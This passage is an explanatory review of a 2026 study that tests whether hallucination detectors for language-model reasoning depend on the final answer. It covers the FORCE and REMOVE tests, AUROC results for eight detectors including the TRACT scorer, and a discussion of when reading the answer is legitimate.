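In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) test for this by changing the answer and keeping the reasoning. Their FORCE test replaces the final answer in every sampled response with the correct one, stated in a standard form. Their REMOVE test deletes the steps that state the answer. Each response keeps its original label, so one that was wrong still counts as wrong after FORCE gives it the correct answer.

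They ran both tests with Gemma-3-27B, GPT-OSS-120B, LLaMA-3-70B, Nemotron-30B and Amazon Nova Pro. The four benchmarks cover tracking objects as people swap them (BBH-Tracking), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition maths (MATH-500) and judging causal claims (CausalT5K). Each model wrote ten responses of at most 2,048 tokens to each question.

Seven existing detectors compare the responses in different ways, from exact matches between answers to similarity between whole texts. The most elaborate, RACE, combines the consistency of the reasoning across samples, uncertainty about the answer, the fit between reasoning and answer, and coherence within each trace. TRACT is the researchers' own scorer. The table shows the study's AUROCs, averaged over all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

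| Detector | FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match between answers | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled as a confidence | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Non-contradiction between responses | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| BERTScore | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Cosine similarity of sentence vectors | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Semantic embedding uncertainty | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| RACE | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| TRACT | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Some individual results changed much more than the averages did. With Gemma on BBH-Tracking, RACE had an AUROC of 0.76 under FORCE and 0.55 under REMOVE. With Gemma on GPQA Diamond, its AUROC was 0.24 under FORCE, a mostly reversed ranking, and 0.59 under REMOVE. On MATH-500, the rescaled semantic entropy was at chance under FORCE but reached 0.77 for GPT-OSS and 0.80 for Nemotron under REMOVE. The reasoning was the same in both tests, so these detectors must depend heavily on how the answer appears.

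Some of the FORCE results follow from arithmetic, so they confirm what the methods compare but aren't surprising. If all ten responses to every question end with the true answer, exact matching gives every question the same score, and its AUROC must be 0.50. Semantic entropy also had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 in all 20 combinations, presumably for the same reason.

Non-contradiction, BERTScore and cosine similarity differed by less than 0.07 between FORCE and REMOVE on BBH-Tracking, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. They were less stable on CausalT5K, where BERTScore fell from 0.65 to 0.36 with Nemotron. Similar results under the two tests don't prove that a detector relies on the reasoning, because both tests remove the original answer.

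Another experiment gave the detectors GPQA Diamond responses one step at a time and tracked when each score changed. The scores from exact matching and RACE changed most when the final answer appeared. Scores from the other five existing detectors changed mainly during the early steps and then levelled off. TRACT's score changed more evenly over the trace.

### A scorer built from wording and step length

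TRACT needs only the text of the sampled traces. It rests on the idea that correct reasoning settles while wrong reasoning wanders, and it measures this with eleven simple features in three groups:

- Coherence covers the number of question marks per step, the average step length, and the share of steps no longer than the step before.
- Structure covers whether hedging words such as "maybe" and "however" become more frequent, how often steps contain a colon, the length of the longest step, the number of steps in the longest trace, and whether step lengths become more irregular.
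- Content covers how much the vocabulary differs between traces at the middle and at the end, and how often consecutive steps repeat a capitalised word.

The score falls with the number of colons and the length of the longest step, and rises with every other feature. TRACT rescales the features and gives them equal fixed weights within each group, so it needs no training on graded answers.

The structure group always counts in full. The other two groups get a weight that depends on $\bar{w}$, the average number of words per step:

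$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{(\bar{w}-28)^2}{100}\right).$$

The weight is zero at 28 words per step, 0.63 at 38 and 0.98 at 48. It is meant to exclude these features in long prose, where a question may be part of a careful explanation, but it excludes them only near 28 words. At 48 words, where steps are even more like prose, the features count almost in full.

TRACT had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 20 combinations under FORCE and in 14 under REMOVE. Its AUROC ranged from 0.84 for Nemotron on BBH-Tracking to 0.45, below chance, for Nova Pro on the same benchmark. On CausalT5K, the structure group was the best single group, at 0.66. On MATH-500, the content group alone reached 0.80.

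TRACT was stable between the two tests largely because it is designed to delete announcements such as "Final Answer:" before it computes anything. Its average on MATH-500 still fell from 0.79 on the unmodified responses to 0.72 under FORCE and 0.74 under REMOVE, so some of its signal must have been in text that the two tests changed.

TRACT may also read the answer indirectly. The sentence "Therefore, the remaining amount is 12", which the paper gives as an example of a reasoning step, states the answer without any of the phrases that mark an announcement. If one trace ends with "so he pays 12 dollars" and another with "so he pays 15 dollars", the two sentences share four of six distinct words, and TRACT records a vocabulary difference of 0.33 that comes entirely from the answer. This kind of agreement could partly explain the content group's strong result on MATH-500. A stricter test would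 delete every mention of the answer from the trace.

### Is reading the answer a fault?

A detector that reads the final answer serves a user who only wants to know whether that answer is right. A perfect answer checker that ignores the reasoning would correctly accept every answer after FORCE, but its AUROC on the test would be 0.50 because there would be no wrong answers left to detect. A low result under FORCE therefore doesn't show that a detector is bad at finding wrong answers, though it does count against a claim that the detector assesses reasoning.

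Zollicoffer and colleagues also provide evidence that the answer is useful. They trained a small classifier on graded examples to combine TRACT with each of the other detectors on unmodified responses. Adding exact matching between answers improved on TRACT alone in 19 of 20 combinations and raised the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79. Training explains part of the gain, since a classifier can correct a score that ranks responses backwards, as TRACT did for Nova Pro on BBH-Tracking, but agreement between answers was still one of the most reliable additions.

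Reading uncertainty from the final answer alone is risky when a model repeats the same mistake, which the Qwen3 models Althoubi tested did more often when they reasoned first. Differences between the reasoning traces could still reveal such an error. A detector that depends on the final answer may also fail for trivial reasons, such as the response reaching its length limit before the model states an answer.

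The reasoning itself matters when a person will reuse a derivation or a developer wants to reward sound steps in training. Neither FORCE nor REMOVE can show that a detector suits these purposes, and Zollicoffer and colleagues describe passing them as necessary but not sufficient. The labels in both tests record only whether the original answer was right, so a lucky guess after faulty reasoning counts as correct. Testing the reasoning would require a label for each step. In the solution that ended in 23, the first expansion was right and only the later "correction" was wrong, but a single label marks the entire trace as an error.
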